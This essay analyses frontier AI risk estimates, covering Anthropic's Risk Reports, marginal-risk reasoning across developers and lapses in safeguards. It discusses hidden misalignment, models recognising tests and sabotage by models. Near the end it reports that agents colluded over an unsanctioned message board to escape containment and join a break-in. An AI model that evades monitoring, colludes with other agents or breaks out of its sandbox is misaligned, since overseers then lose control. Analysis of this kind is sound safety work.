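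The sabotage rating depends on how Anthropic's staff use its models. The company gives two illustrative cases. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed what they did closely, a very harmful act of sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would be "highly plausible". The difference between the cases lies partly in what models can do, and partly in how much work employees hand over and how carefully they check it. Oversight could become that low without anyone at the company deciding it should, if busy teams checked a little less each month.

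Later decisions also matter. Anthropic concludes that its development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. These benefits depend on what future managers do with that position. If they used it mainly to sell more powerful models, the same development would have a worse balance of benefits and risks.

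The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, rests its conclusion about misalignment on eight main claims. Five of them show how much the conclusion depends on different kinds of assumption:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would be likely to limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts.
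- Safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
- The assessors have considered the threats well enough.

Whether the models have covert capabilities or hidden misalignment is a fact about the models. The claims about safeguards depend partly on people, because these measures include human review of code changes. The safeguards also include sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computing environment.

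Safeguards reduce risk least in the most worrying case, pervasive hidden misalignment, so the conclusion relies heavily on that case being rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 2% chance and that safeguards would stop the resulting catastrophe 60% of the time, leaving a risk of 0.8%. If the models had fooled their testers and the true chance were 10%, the remaining risk would be 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

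METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has disagreed with parts of both reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement matters because crossing a threshold can change what the company has to do.

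### When every developer counts only its own margin

For a company that can control only itself, marginal risk is the right figure for deciding whether to stop. If the total risk is 16% when it carries on carefully and 18% when it stops, stopping makes a catastrophe more likely, despite the company's own 4% risk. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who works in a dangerous hospital because patients would be worse off without her.

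But all developers can use this argument at once. Suppose five identical companies create a 20% risk of catastrophe if they all continue and no risk if they all stop. If one stops alone, the other four take over its staff and customers, and the risk falls only to 19%. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of one percentage point. These add up to five points, so no company reports the other 15. A regulator could reduce the risk by all 20 points by stopping all five companies.

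The total risk can also grow through a series of releases that are each judged acceptable. Suppose the five companies take turns releasing stronger models, and each release adds one point to the risk, given what the others have already released. A rule that allowed any release adding less than two points would approve every one of them, because the baseline for judging each release would include the earlier ones. After each company had released two models, the total would be ten points higher.

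The developer's estimate of its margin is also hard to check. In the earlier example, the margin changes from 3 points to −2 only because the assumed risk from rivals if the developer stopped rises from 13% to 18%. Nobody can observe that risk while the developer continues, and the developer has a commercial reason to believe the higher figure.

Anthropic's policy offers some protection against abuse of the argument. If the company finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly justifies going ahead on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the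 company's directors, must both approve the report. But they would be judging only Anthropic's decision, and even if every company applied such a rule honestly, that would not produce a joint decision by all of them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let rivals' conduct affect their standards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first identifies dangerous capabilities and then judges whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly tests for dangerous capabilities and then reviews whether safeguards make deployment acceptable. It said its adoption of these measures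 might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), companies also judge whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place, but they are expected to include a safety margin for uncertainty about the safeguards, including the chance that somebody gets around them or switches them off. In the invented example, a company would have to take the 10% seriously and could not report only the 4%. The Code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties apply to each provider separately, so a rival's carelessness would not obviously excuse a company.

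### How the assumptions have held up

Anyone who estimates the risk in 2030 "under the current policy" is assuming that the policy will be more stable than Anthropic's has been. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. The apparent promise to pause lasted about two and a half years. Not every revision loosened the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

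Companies also depart from rules they haven't changed. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay probably made little difference, but a weak test can make a model look less capable than it is, which lowers the estimated risk before anyone considers safeguards.

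A more serious lapse involved the filters meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February Risk Report listed real-time filters among its safeguards during that period. Contractors may be less dangerous than anonymous users, and the lapse alone is no evidence that any of them sought a weapon. But the report's readers would have assumed that a safeguard was working when it was off for one group of users. In the invented example's terms, they would have used the 4% when part of the 10% already applied.

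The new reporting system deserves some credit, because Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because the company revealed a good deal of alarming information that it didn't have to. The Next Web adds that Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the change reflects more capable models, weaker safeguards or a more cautious assessment.

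The condition for entering a new danger level has also changed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research now covers cases where the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In July 2026 the company clarified that AI would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold.

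The two statements are compatible, because one is about an existing model and the other is a forecast of the company's own research. But they may have different consequences. The policy requires an outside review when a report on a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, leaves out important information. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead also applies if such a model is imminent. A reader who knows only that the company has "met the threshold" can't tell which of these rules now applies.

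Later that month, two events gave conflicting evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that on 18 November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement highlighting the company's risk-taking. The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the new shareholders might be expected to make a pause less likely. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

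The pause in general release is good evidence that a company may sometimes stop without having firmly promised to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model, because a company can pause general release and still use new models internally. A forecaster should give pauses in release and in training separate probabilities, because sabotage inside the company, unlike misuse by customers, can happen without a release.

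The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face cast doubt on a different assumption, that a company can contain its systems while it tests them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. An assessment would have missed this risk if it counted only the danger from released products, or if it treated each agent's containment as an independent barrier, since the agents could help one another get past it. Anthropic's August report also relies partly on sandboxing. OpenAI's failure is a reason for any developer to raise its estimate of how often such safeguards fail, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's sandboxes are equally weak.

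It also gives other developers a reason to raise their estimates of the risk from rivals. Suppose the invented developer adds five points to that risk whether it goes ahead or stops, raising it from 12% or 13% to 17% or 18%. Total risk rises from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the developer's marginal risk, if its own safeguards hold, is still 3 points.
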